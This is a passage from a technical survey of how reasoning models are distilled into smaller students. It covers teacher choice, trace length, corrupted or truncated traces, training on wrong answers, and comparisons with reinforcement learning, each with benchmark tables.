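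Qwen3-4B-Thinking has 4 billion parameters and R1 has 671 billion, but the Llama student performed equally well when trained on either model's answers, and the Qwen2.5-7B student performed better when trained on Qwen3-4B-Thinking's. The rank correlation between a teacher's own score and its student's score, calculated from the full results for all 11 teachers, is about 0.5 for the Qwen3-14B student and close to zero for the Qwen2.5 students with 7 and 3 billion parameters.

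Programming shows a similar pattern. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on training data for reasoning models, models trained on QwQ-32B's answers scored higher than those trained on R1's, by an average of 1.9 points in code and 2.6 in mathematics. Yet R1 itself scored higher than QwQ-32B on several tests, and led by nine points on one of them, the competition programming test CodeElo.

Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, ran a larger comparison that included LiveCodeBench. They collected answers from three reasoning models to the same 1.89 million questions, asking each model again until its answer passed an automatic check. They then trained a Qwen2.5-32B student on each model's answers. The table shows the students' scores, with the average number of tokens per answer in brackets.

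| Test | AM-Thinking-v1 as teacher | Qwen3-235B-A22B as teacher | DeepSeek-R1 as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.3% (15,274) | 79.4% (13,516) | 70.9% (11,853) |
| AIME 2025 | 72.2% (18,199) | 62.2% (16,976) | 52.8% (13,496) |
| MATH-500 | 98.4% (3,496) | 93.9% (6,429) | 95.8% (3,613) |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9% (23,427) | 59.6% (13,577) | 57.0% (30,731) |

AM-Thinking-v1 and R1 wrote training answers of almost the same average length, about 3,760 and 3,780 tokens. But on AIME 2025, the student trained on AM-Thinking-v1's answers wrote answers about a third longer than the student trained on R1's, and scored 19 points higher. The extra length may account for some of that lead. Length alone doesn't explain the ranking, though, because R1's student wrote the longest answers on LiveCodeBench and had the lowest score. AM-Thinking-v1, the teacher with the best results, was the research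 team's own model, so other teams have reason to repeat the test.

### Familiar and unfamiliar traces

Researchers have looked for a way to predict which traces will suit a student before training on them. One candidate is the fine-tuning loss. Tian and colleagues found that AM-Thinking-v1's answers gave the lowest loss in their experiment, and took this as a sign that their student could learn from those answers easily.

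Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found the opposite relationship. They collected traces from gpt-oss-120b and a May 2025 version of R1 for about 500,000 mathematics problems and kept only the correct traces. Four base models reached a loss of 0.2 to 0.3 when trained on R1's traces, compared with about 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces. But all four had higher average scores after training on the gpt-oss traces, by about five points for the three Qwen models and 21 for Llama-3.1-8B.

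Neither longer training nor raising the students' output limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens closed the gap. Much of R1's text was easy to predict, which lowered the average loss without giving the student much to learn. Losses on the two teachers' text were similar at the words that mark a change of direction in the reasoning.

The researchers attribute the difference in scores to the style of reasoning. R1 often switched approaches before following one very far, while gpt-oss tended to pursue one line of deduction. The students picked up these habits, and those trained on R1's traces often got stuck in unproductive alternatives. When the researchers removed the traces that branched most often from R1's dataset, average scores rose by up to 3.6 points, even with less training data.

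These results also seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues, whose Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B students both did better with R1 than with gpt-oss-120b. The most obvious difference is that Li and colleagues used about 100 times as many problems. A student may need many examples before it can use an unfamiliar style, and with only 5,000 it may do better with traces closer to what it would already write. To test this, researchers would have to compare the same two teachers at different numbers of problems, with all other conditions fixed.

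Yang and colleagues propose a measure that takes account of both novelty and familiarity. For each token in a trace, they calculate its surprisal, −log p, where p is the student's probability before training. They also find its rank among all the tokens the student could have chosen, with 1 for the most likely. The score for the whole trace is

RSR = Σₜ rankₜ / Σₜ surprisalₜ,

and lower values are better. RSR stands for rank-surprisal ratio.

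Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.05 but ranks it second. Its surprisal is 3.0, so its ratio of rank to surprisal is 0.67. A token with a probability of 0.9 and a rank of 1 has a ratio of 9.5 because it contains almost nothing new. A token with a probability of 0.001 and a rank of 40 is new, but its ratio is 5.8 because it is far from anything the student was likely to write. The best traces contain many tokens like the first, which the student would rarely have picked but already ranks near the top.

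Across the 11 teachers, the measure had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' scores after training, much higher than the correlation between the teachers' own scores and the students' scores. It needs only one pass of the student over the traces, so a developer can compare teachers using a small sample. However, all the correlations come from sets of 5,000 problems. If students can adapt to unfamiliar traces given enough data, a developer who relies on a measure taken before training could reject a teacher that would have worked well in a larger run.

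### Small students and long traces

The best solution length, like the best teacher, depends on the student's size. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) compares students trained on long and short chains of thought. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gained about 15 points on average across the mathematics tests when it learned from long chains. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored more than 10 points lower on MATH and AMC after training on long chains than after training on short ones. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer generally learned more from short chains.

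That comparison used only about 8,000 examples. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would change the result. They trained nine instruction-tuned models on 8,000 to 220,000 of R1's mathematics traces and averaged their scores over AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

After training on 8,000 traces, even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. It passed its original score with 16,000 and reached 66% with 32,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 to get slightly above its starting point. The smallest students were still below their original scores after training on all 220,000 traces, with Qwen2.5-0.5B falling from 14% to 11% and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

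The students appear to have picked up the style of long reasoning before they could use it well. On MATH-500, the share of the Qwen students' answers with some reflection rose from under 5% to about 75% after only 8,000 examples. For the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter students, answers with reflection were roughly 2,000 tokens longer than those without, but many of the added steps contained new mistakes.

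Luo and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems of 5 to 15 operations, which require no knowledge of mathematical methods. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 30% while its average answer grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens. They attribute the decline to accumulated errors. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, a 10-step chain is correct 90% of the time, but a 60-step chain only 55% of the time. Long reasoning helps only if the checks catch more errors than the extra steps introduce. With more training data, the students' answers became shorter and more accurate.

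The amount of data can also explain why Boizard and colleagues saw such large gains with 3-billion-parameter students. They used 1.3 million general questions, more than 100 times as many as the experiment in which short solutions worked better for students of that size. Their students were also base models that had not learned to follow instructions, while Luo and colleagues started with models that already solved mathematics problems in a concise style and could lose that skill.

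A developer with a small student and only a few thousand examples can also mix long and short solutions. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, small students trained on one long solution for every four short ones did better than those trained on either kind alone.

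## Experiments that damage or shorten the reasoning

Luo and colleagues found that small student models copy the style of long reasoning before they can use it well. It is less obvious what students learn from traces that do help them. A trace contains facts, such as formulas and intermediate results. It also demonstrates a way of working, which includes splitting up a problem, trying an approach, checking it and changing course. Its surface style includes its length and words such as "wait". To find out which of these a student needs, researchers damage one of them in the training data and measure how much accuracy the student loses.

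### Scrambled digits and shuffled steps

For *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,618 correct mathematics answers from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Each answer had a thinking part and a final step-by-step solution. They altered the answers in different ways and fine-tuned a copy of the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version.

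Some versions changed the content of the steps, for example by replacing digits with random ones. For others, the team used a language model to divide the thinking into steps, then deleted steps, shuffled them or replaced them with steps from other problems. These versions kept the final solution intact. The scores below are averages over four sets of competition problems: MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

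| Training traces | Average score | Tokens per AIME answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 56.7% | 825 |
| Intact | 66.3% | 13,088 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | not given |
| 70% of digits scrambled | 62.0% | not given |
| All digits scrambled | 2.7% | not given |
| All "wait"-type keywords removed | 63.0% | not given |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 18,054 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% | 6,798 |
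| All thinking deleted, solution kept | 49.5% | 620 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% | 5,304 |

Li and colleagues conclude that student models need the logical structure of a trace but are largely insensitive to errors within its steps. Models trained on traces with wrong answers scored 3.2 points lower than those trained on intact traces, while shuffling the steps eliminated the entire gain from training.

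The loss from wrong content looks larger as a share of the gain from intact traces, which was only 9.6 points. The student kept 67% of that gain with wrong answers and 55% with 70% of the digits scrambled. But these differences are noisy, since three of AIME's 30 problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost with wrong answers. Removing half of the keywords even gave a higher score (65.9%) than removing a fifth of them (62.3%).

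The collapse to 2.7% shows that content matters once enough of it is corrupted, and simple arithmetic suggests why the drop was so sudden. Scrambling replaces a digit with a random one from 0 to 9. If this happens to 70% of digits, the correct digit still appears 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the time, and each of the nine wrong digits only 7% of the time. A student that writes its most likely token would therefore still tend to write the correct digit. When every digit is random, all ten are equally common, so the training data no longer favors the correct one.

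### Why keywords and length are not enough

If words like "wait" produced the gain, removing them from the training data should eliminate it. The student kept about two thirds of it.

Students can also write many of these words without becoming more accurate. Li and colleagues report that a student trained on traces with 67% of the steps deleted used 45 times as many keywords as before training and wrote answers nine times as long. The lengths in their appendix imply a smaller increase in length, about fivefold on average. The student's average score fell by three points.

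Shuffling the traces is a better test of the effect of length, because it doesn't shorten them. On all four tests, the student trained on shuffled traces wrote longer answers and used more keywords than the one trained on intact traces, but it scored about the same as the untrained student. More than 92% of its answers began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. It also referred to calculations and cases that it had never introduced.

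Long answers full of doubts are therefore not enough to produce the gain, but they may be necessary. The student trained without any thinking wrote about 600 tokens per answer and did worse than before training. No version in the experiment combined orderly reasoning with very short text.

### Wrong answers as training data

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested training on wrong answers on a larger scale. They had Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect traces, and trained students on one set or the other. On five mathematics tests, the students trained on incorrect traces improved 94.7% as much as those trained on correct traces.

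The students also took LiveCodeBench, although all their training problems were in mathematics. The table gives the results with the standard fine-tuning loss.

| Student | Maths, before training | Maths, correct traces | Maths, incorrect traces | Code, before training | Code, correct traces | Code, incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 8.9% | 13.8% | 14.3% |
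| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 19.8% | 29.4% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 5.6% | 29.4% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 17.7% | 21.5% | 21.3% |

In programming, training on incorrect traces instead of correct ones changed each student's score by at most 1.4 points. On a newer version of LiveCodeBench, the four students averaged 9.3% before training, 16.6% after training on correct traces and 16.9% after training on incorrect ones. In mathematics, Llama lost the most from incorrect traces, keeping only 79% of the gain it made with correct ones.

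Many of the incorrect traces were nearly right. One problem was to compute the product 8/4 · 12/8 · … · 2008/2004, in which almost everything cancels, leaving 502. In the incorrect trace, the model finds the pattern and cancels the terms properly, but starts from the second factor and arrives at 503/2. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies mainly to local slips like this one and may not extend to reasoning that is wrong throughout.

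With only 512 correct reasoning traces, adding five incorrect ones for each correct one raised a small student model's average mathematics score from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. The result matters for developers who use rejection sampling, because they usually throw incorrect traces away.

### Short traces, long traces and the choice of loss

Although the paper is about long chains of thought, the teacher in its main experiment ran with thinking mode off and produced traces averaging 1,337 tokens. With thinking mode on, the teacher produced a separate set of long traces averaging 9,062 tokens.

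The main result is therefore mostly about direct answers, so it is more relevant to chat models but weaker evidence about long reasoning. The students' answers also stayed short, with Qwen3-4B-Base averaging about 1,400 tokens before training and 1,500 afterwards. In a smaller comparison using the teacher's thinking mode, the same student scored 46.5% in mathematics after training on correct traces and 44.4% after training on incorrect ones, which preserved 92% of the gain from correct traces. Yu and colleagues did not report programming scores for that comparison.

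Another reason for caution is that three of the four students were base models, which have had little practice at answering questions in a consistent form. Before this training, Qwen3-4B-Base already solved 62.8% of the mathematics problems at least once in 16 attempts. Much of its improvement may have come from learning to give a clean, complete answer, which a model can learn just as well from a trace with a wrong result.

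A comparison of loss functions supports this reading. Some researchers replace the standard loss for each token, −log p, with −p, where p is the probability the student assigns to the token. This puts less weight on unlikely tokens. The slopes with respect to p are −1/p and −1, so at a probability of 0.05, the standard loss is 20 times as steep. The table shows the average mathematics scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, which started at 19.1%.

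| Training traces | Mean length | Standard loss (−log p) | Alternative loss (−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short solutions from a public dataset | 426 tokens | 22.8% | 37.4% |
| Teacher with thinking off | 1,337 tokens | 42.8% | 44.1% |
| Teacher with thinking on | 9,062 tokens | 45.6% | 40.5% |

Yu and colleagues argue that unlikely tokens in short solutions are mostly noise, so a student does better by ignoring them. In long traces, many unlikely tokens mark a change of direction or the end of the reasoning, so the student has to learn them. After training on long traces with the alternative loss, two of the students averaged more than 20,000 tokens per answer.

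With the alternative loss, training on short solutions gave the student almost three quarters of the gain it got from training on the teacher's direct answers, so most of that gain didn't depend on how a reasoning model works.

### Training on half a trace

If students mainly learn a way of working, they may not need complete reasoning traces. In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) kept only the first half of each training example, which contained the question and the early reasoning. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on five public datasets, using both the written tokens and a larger Qwen3 model's probabilities.

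Students trained on the first half of each example reached, on average, about 91% of the accuracy of students trained on complete examples (range 75% to 99%). Training time, memory use and computation fell by about half. Students trained on the second half did much worse.

The 91% is a share of the final score, so it overstates how much of the improvement was kept. If complete traces raised a student's score from 10% to 30%, 91% of the final score would be 27.3%, a gain of 17.3 points, or about 87% of the original 20-point gain.

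Chen and colleagues also found that, in a sample of traces, the correct answer typically first appeared near the middle. The first half already included several moments of doubt and correction, and much of the rest consisted of checks and restatements. But the team had excluded examples of 4,000 tokens or more and tested only mathematics. On harder problems, the correct answer might first appear much later.

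Results are more mixed for longer traces. In *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used R1's answers to 1,000 problems, which averaged about 9,000 tokens, and cut the traces at different points. Keeping more of each trace generally raised scores on AIME problems but lowered them on MATH-500. Their method uses the student model to determine how much of each trace is enough, and the student then completes the solution. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, the average score was 39.6%, compared with 36.0% for full traces. Training on the shortened traces without the student's endings gave 35.9%.

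Cutting a reasoning trace short can also do harm when an answer or action has to follow it. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model that operates websites completed 41.5% of tasks after training on full reasoning and 33.6% after training on actions alone. The rate was 31.0% when the researchers limited each block of reasoning to 500 characters, and 26.8% when they limited it to 250. The students trained on shortened reasoning learned to stop mid-thought and act anyway. In the mathematics experiments, the examples ended where the reasoning was cut, so the student never saw an answer follow unfinished reasoning.

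Pruning words from throughout a trace shortens it without cutting it off suddenly. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026), a student model trained on traces pruned to 70% of their length wrote 134 tokens per school-level problem, compared with 189 after training on full traces. The full traces were already short, so the result doesn't show how far long traces can be pruned.

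### Twenty examples, and attempts to do without a teacher

A very small training set can teach a model few new facts. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 20 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. The fine-tuned model scored 17.1% on 256 problems from the AIME and HMMT competitions, compared with 11.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a much larger chat model specialised in mathematics.

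The team then tried to get the same effect without a reasoning model. It asked a chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to think aloud, doubt itself and backtrack, then had it edit the results to add checks and reflection. The team also asked volunteers with experience in mathematics competitions to write out their full thought process for 50 problems, and revised these solutions three times to make them more like a search for the answer.

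| Training data | Examples | Mean tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ traces, correct | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% |
| QwQ traces, incorrect | 50 | 3,303 | 21.2% |
| QwQ traces, common keywords removed | 50 | 3,279 | 18.7% |
| Chat model prompted to think aloud | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5% |
| The same answers, edited to add reflection | 4,953 | 1,345 | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, final version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% |
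| Human solutions, edited by the chat model | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% |

Neither substitute worked. The human solutions were almost as long as QwQ's and included phrases such as "But wait", which is more evidence that length and keywords aren't enough. When the average length of QwQ's traces rose from about 2,400 tokens to 6,000, the score rose from 19.7% to 23.3%, so length helps somewhat when the reasoning is good.

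After the same training on 20 examples, students with 7 and 14 billion parameters did no better than the chat model used for comparison. Even the best 32-billion-parameter student failed more than three quarters of the problems. A few traces seem to change how a capable model uses its abilities, but they don't replace large-scale training.

### Testing the case for behaviour over knowledge

Yu and colleagues call their explanation the behavioural hypothesis. It holds that distillation mainly teaches a student to organise what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step reasoning. Taken together, the experiments suggest this argument for it:

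1. Errors in the facts of a trace cost the student little.
2. Damage to the order of the reasoning costs it a great deal.
3. Students improve even when the traces contain no new knowledge for them.
4. Therefore, students learn mainly a way of working.

**Errors in the facts.** The evidence suggests only that training can tolerate scattered mistakes. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a chat model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma-2-2B scored 8% on MATH-500 after training on these, compared with 19% after training on ordinary attempts that ended in a wrong answer and 23% after training on attempts that ended in the right one.

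The harm from training on incorrect examples also depends on the task. In Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, the same student scored 36% when trained on correct traces and 16% when trained on incorrect ones. On MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, each of three students scored between two and six points lower when trained on programs that failed at least one test than when trained on working programs.

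A correct answer is also weak evidence that the steps behind it are sound. Chandra and colleagues examined ten of the chat model's solutions that had correct answers and judged four to be fundamentally flawed. Experiments that sort traces by final answer therefore compare two groups that each mix good and bad steps, so a small difference between the groups is less surprising.

Shuffling the steps of a reasoning trace disturbs the way of working it shows and also damages its factual content, because a step that uses an earlier result becomes false or meaningless if that result now comes later. The shuffled text is also unlike anything a language model would normally write.

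That last point allows another explanation. Chandra and colleagues suggest, for their own results, that students learn best from text close to what they would write themselves. They had a model paraphrase human solutions without changing the mathematics. Gemma-2-9B scored 30% on MATH-500 after training on the original wording and 37% after training on the paraphrases, which also beat training on the teacher's own correct solutions. Familiarity could also help explain why QwQ's traces worked so well for Du and colleagues, whose student was another Qwen model, and why the human solutions improved after a Qwen model edited them.

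Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the student models that Li, Xi and colleagues trained learned more from gpt-oss's traces than from R1's, which were more predictable. Removing the R1 traces that branched most often also improved the students, even though those traces were correct and in their original order. The pattern of reasoning therefore seems to matter on its own, but no experiment here varied it while keeping both the facts and the familiarity of the text constant.

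**Traces for problems the student can already solve.** Yu and colleagues selected problems that a student already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, which gave 444 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. They generated enough traces for these problems to match the size of the main dataset. Training on them improved the students almost as much as training on 3,000 random problems did, and the teacher was smaller than either student. The students can't have gained much from learning the answers to particular problems. They may still have learned new methods, since a problem that a student can solve one way may have a better solution.

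In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed most of the mathematics as well. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 traces from the Countdown game, which needs trial and error but only basic arithmetic, and compared this with training on about as many traces from other subjects.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% |
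| Countdown, full traces | 41.7% | 43.8% |
| Mathematics, full traces | 66.0% | 55.1% |
| Programming, full traces | 60.3% | 66.9% |
| Mathematics, thinking removed | 17.0% | 40.3% |

Training on traces from Countdown, an arithmetic game, raised the student's AIME score by 27 points, so the student must have learned something general. This strongly supports the behavioural hypothesis, but the gain was only about half of the gain from mathematics traces. On LiveCodeBench, Countdown traces gave about a third of the gain from mathematics traces and a fifth of the gain from programming traces. The subject of the traces evidently matters too, whether because the traces supply knowledge or because each subject has its own ways of working.

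The student model also needs knowledge of its own. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker base model, gained less than one point on both MATH-500 and the AIME from the Countdown traces. Li and colleagues similarly found that students gained little from long traces if they rarely solved olympiad problems even when given several attempts.

For a capable student model, much of the gain comes from using existing knowledge more effectively, and scattered errors in the traces do little harm. But the experiments don't show that new knowledge is unimportant, and some pass@k results suggest that it matters, so "behaviour, not knowledge" is too broad a conclusion.

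A higher score does not prove that the student reasons the way the traces demonstrate. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on valid solutions to school-level problems and then checked the models' own reasoning. On problems harder than those in training, correct answers increasingly came with invalid reasoning. More than half of the invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because they misused the relationships in the problem.

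### What is left for a model that answers directly

If students learn a method that they carry out in writing, a chat model that can't write at length should benefit much less. The last row of the table shows a test of this, in which Ren and colleagues kept the questions and final solutions from the full mathematics traces but removed the thinking. The student's AIME score rose by 2.3 points, compared with 51.3 with the full traces, and its LiveCodeBench score rose by 2.8, compared with 17.6.

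Yu and colleagues got a similar result. They trained the same base model on Qwen3-4B's direct answers, and it scored 17.5% on AIME 2024, writing about 2,400 tokens per problem. Trained on the same teacher's long traces, it scored 33.1% and wrote about 12,700 tokens. The two teams used teachers of very different sizes, but the student scored about 17% both times when it answered without long reasoning.

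A chat model can perform worse than it did before training if the training data omits the reasoning, as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did when Li and colleagues trained it on only QwQ's final solutions. Its answers also became shorter, which may explain part of the decline.

Unlike Ai2's Instruct model, none of these students trained on full traces before learning to answer directly. The Instruct model's gain of 5.6 points on MATH suggests that some of what a model learns from traces can carry over into short answers, but the gain is small compared with what the same kind of training gives a model that can write out its reasoning.

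## Distillation compared with reinforcement learning on the same student

Several teams have trained the same starting model separately with distillation and with reinforcement learning, to test whether the gains from distillation require a teacher. Reinforcement learning with checked answers needs only problems, an automatic checker and the student's own attempts. If it produces the same score as distillation, the developer could have done without the teacher's outputs. The students are mostly reasoning models that write thousands of tokens per problem, so the results are better evidence of where the skill comes from than of how well a chat model can answer briefly.

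### DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek compared the two methods, with R1 as the teacher. The supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes two students built on the base model Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek fine-tuned one on about 800,000 samples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. It trained the other by reinforcement learning alone, on mathematics, code and science problems, for more than 10,000 steps.

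| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled student outscored the one trained by reinforcement learning by 26 points on AIME 2024 and 17 on LiveCodeBench, but by less than three on the easier MATH-500. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by reinforcement learning alone need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones. It added that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

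The 2025 AIME took place after DeepSeek had released R1, so neither the teacher nor the student could have trained on its problems. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the distilled student scored 49.6% on it, 23 points below its score on the 2024 exam, while R1 fell by only ten points, from 79.8% to 70.0%. DeepSeek gives no score on the 2025 exam for the student trained by reinforcement learning alone, but other teams have trained the same base model that way. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested three such models in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, and the best scored 33.3%.

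Hu and colleagues also distilled the base model themselves, using R1's answers to all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. R1 answered each problem once, and they kept the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Their student scored 61.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.6% for the best of the three models trained by reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 problems. On AIME 2025 it scored 50.0% (52.9% in another of the paper's tables), about the same as DeepSeek's student, which was trained on 800,000 samples. Its answers were also much longer, averaging about 15,000 tokens on AIME 2025, while the longest average among the three reinforcement-learning models was about 9,500.

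A model trained with reinforcement learning alone may still have seen another model's reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3's base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out reasoning traces as the source of the gains, it also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first public reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps, that model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning without a reasoning model as a teacher, though DeepSeek's earlier attempts with other small models had produced no meaningful gains on the AIME.

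### Magistral and a much smaller gap

Mistral repeated the comparison on a 24-billion-parameter model and got a different result. *Magistral* (2025) reports scores for three versions of Mistral Small 3. One was trained on reasoning traces from the larger Magistral Medium, one with reinforcement learning alone, and one on the traces and then with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled | Distilled, then reinforcement learning |
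|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.8% | 65.4% | 70.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 55.6% | 62.8% |
| MATH-500 | 95.4% | 93.2% | 95.9% |
| GPQA | 68.8% | 63.4% | 68.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (version 5) | 46.4% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

Distillation did better in programming and on AIME 2025, but reinforcement learning alone matched it on AIME 2024 and beat it on MATH-500 and GPQA. Mistral presents these results as contradicting DeepSeek's finding. The distilled model's AIME 2024 score may be slightly inflated, because Mistral used that test to choose which saved version to keep.

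The two experiments differ in at least three ways:

- **The student.** Mistral started from an instruction-tuned model, and DeepSeek from a base model. In a related experiment, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter starting model scored 32.2% on AIME 2024. Hu and colleagues measured 16.8% for Qwen2.5-32B.
- **The teacher.** Magistral Medium scored 73.6% on AIME 2024 and 59.4% on LiveCodeBench, while R1 scored 79.8% and 65.9%. Mistral's distilled student had a weaker model to learn from.
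- **The problems.** Mistral cut about 699,000 mathematics problems to 38,000 that were neither too easy nor too hard. For the final selection it used a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, because a weaker one would have discarded many hard problems as unsolvable.

If these starting scores are comparable, reinforcement learning added about 30 points on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's experiment and 34 in Mistral's. In that case, the gap between distillation and reinforcement learning was smaller in Mistral's experiment mainly because its student started higher and its teacher was weaker, not because its reinforcement learning was far more effective.

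Mistral's third model had the highest score on every test in the table except GPQA. Reinforcement learning after distillation added seven points on AIME 2025 and almost four on LiveCodeBench, so the student could still learn from its own attempts after training on the teacher's outputs.

### Qwen3's comparison from one starting student

The Qwen team compared the methods later in training, starting from a Qwen3 student with 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on a teacher model's answers. They trained two copies further on mathematics and code, one with reinforcement learning and the other with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores each token of the student's own answers.

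| | Starting student | With reinforcement learning | With on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, pass@64 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 42.8% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
| AIME 2025, pass@64 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| MATH-500 | 92.4% | 94.8% | 97.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (version 5) | 42.0% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

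On-policy distillation gave larger gains than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU hours. Scoring every token provides far more information than scoring only the whole answer, which helps explain the difference in compute. But both copies of the student had already learned from a teacher, so the experiment shows how best to continue training a distilled student, not whether the student needed a teacher in the first place.

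The Qwen team also concludes from the pass@64 scores that distillation expanded the range of problems the student could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. A rise of 3.3 points equals one AIME problem, so the conclusion is based on one extra problem solved in each of two years.

### What repeated attempts reveal

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k with a large k tests which problems it can solve at all. A problem that a model solves in 1% of its attempts adds almost nothing to pass@1, but by the formula given earlier for rejection sampling, the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

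Pass@1 and pass@256 can rank models in opposite orders. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and another solves each with probability 0.5. The first model has the higher pass@1 (60% against 50%) but the lower pass@256 (85% against practically 100%).

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this probe on models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better at small k, but their base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, made a model find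 its existing solutions more reliably but added no new ones. Distilled models, by contrast, could solve problems that their base models could not.

With hundreds of attempts, a model may also guess a numerical answer correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. They report similar results in programming, where guessing is much less of a concern because a program has to pass every test.

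Kim and colleagues explain how reinforcement learning can fail to improve a model on hard problems. Training compares several answers to the same problem, often eight. If a model solves a problem twice in 256 attempts, all eight answers are wrong 94% of the time, and when all the answers are equally wrong, they have no effect on training. Easier problems then determine nearly all the changes to the weights, and correct solutions to the hard problem can become rarer.

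The same paper has evidence that reinforcement learning does more than make the model repeat what it could already write. When the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct answers, its MATH-500 score rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on correct answers from the version trained by reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.2%, almost equal to that version's 74.8%. The reinforcement-learned version's answers were evidently better training data, although they were not longer than the base model's and contained fewer words of reflection.

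Researchers dispute whether the limit Yue and colleagues found is permanent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that choosing and ordering problems better can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, and cites earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled training did so.

### Behaviour without new knowledge

Kim and colleagues used pass@k to separate two things a student could get from a teacher, namely a way of reasoning and new knowledge. They compared three models:

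- the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B
- DeepSeek's distilled version of it, trained on about 800,000 samples from R1
- a "reasoning-only" version, trained on correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, but only for problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts

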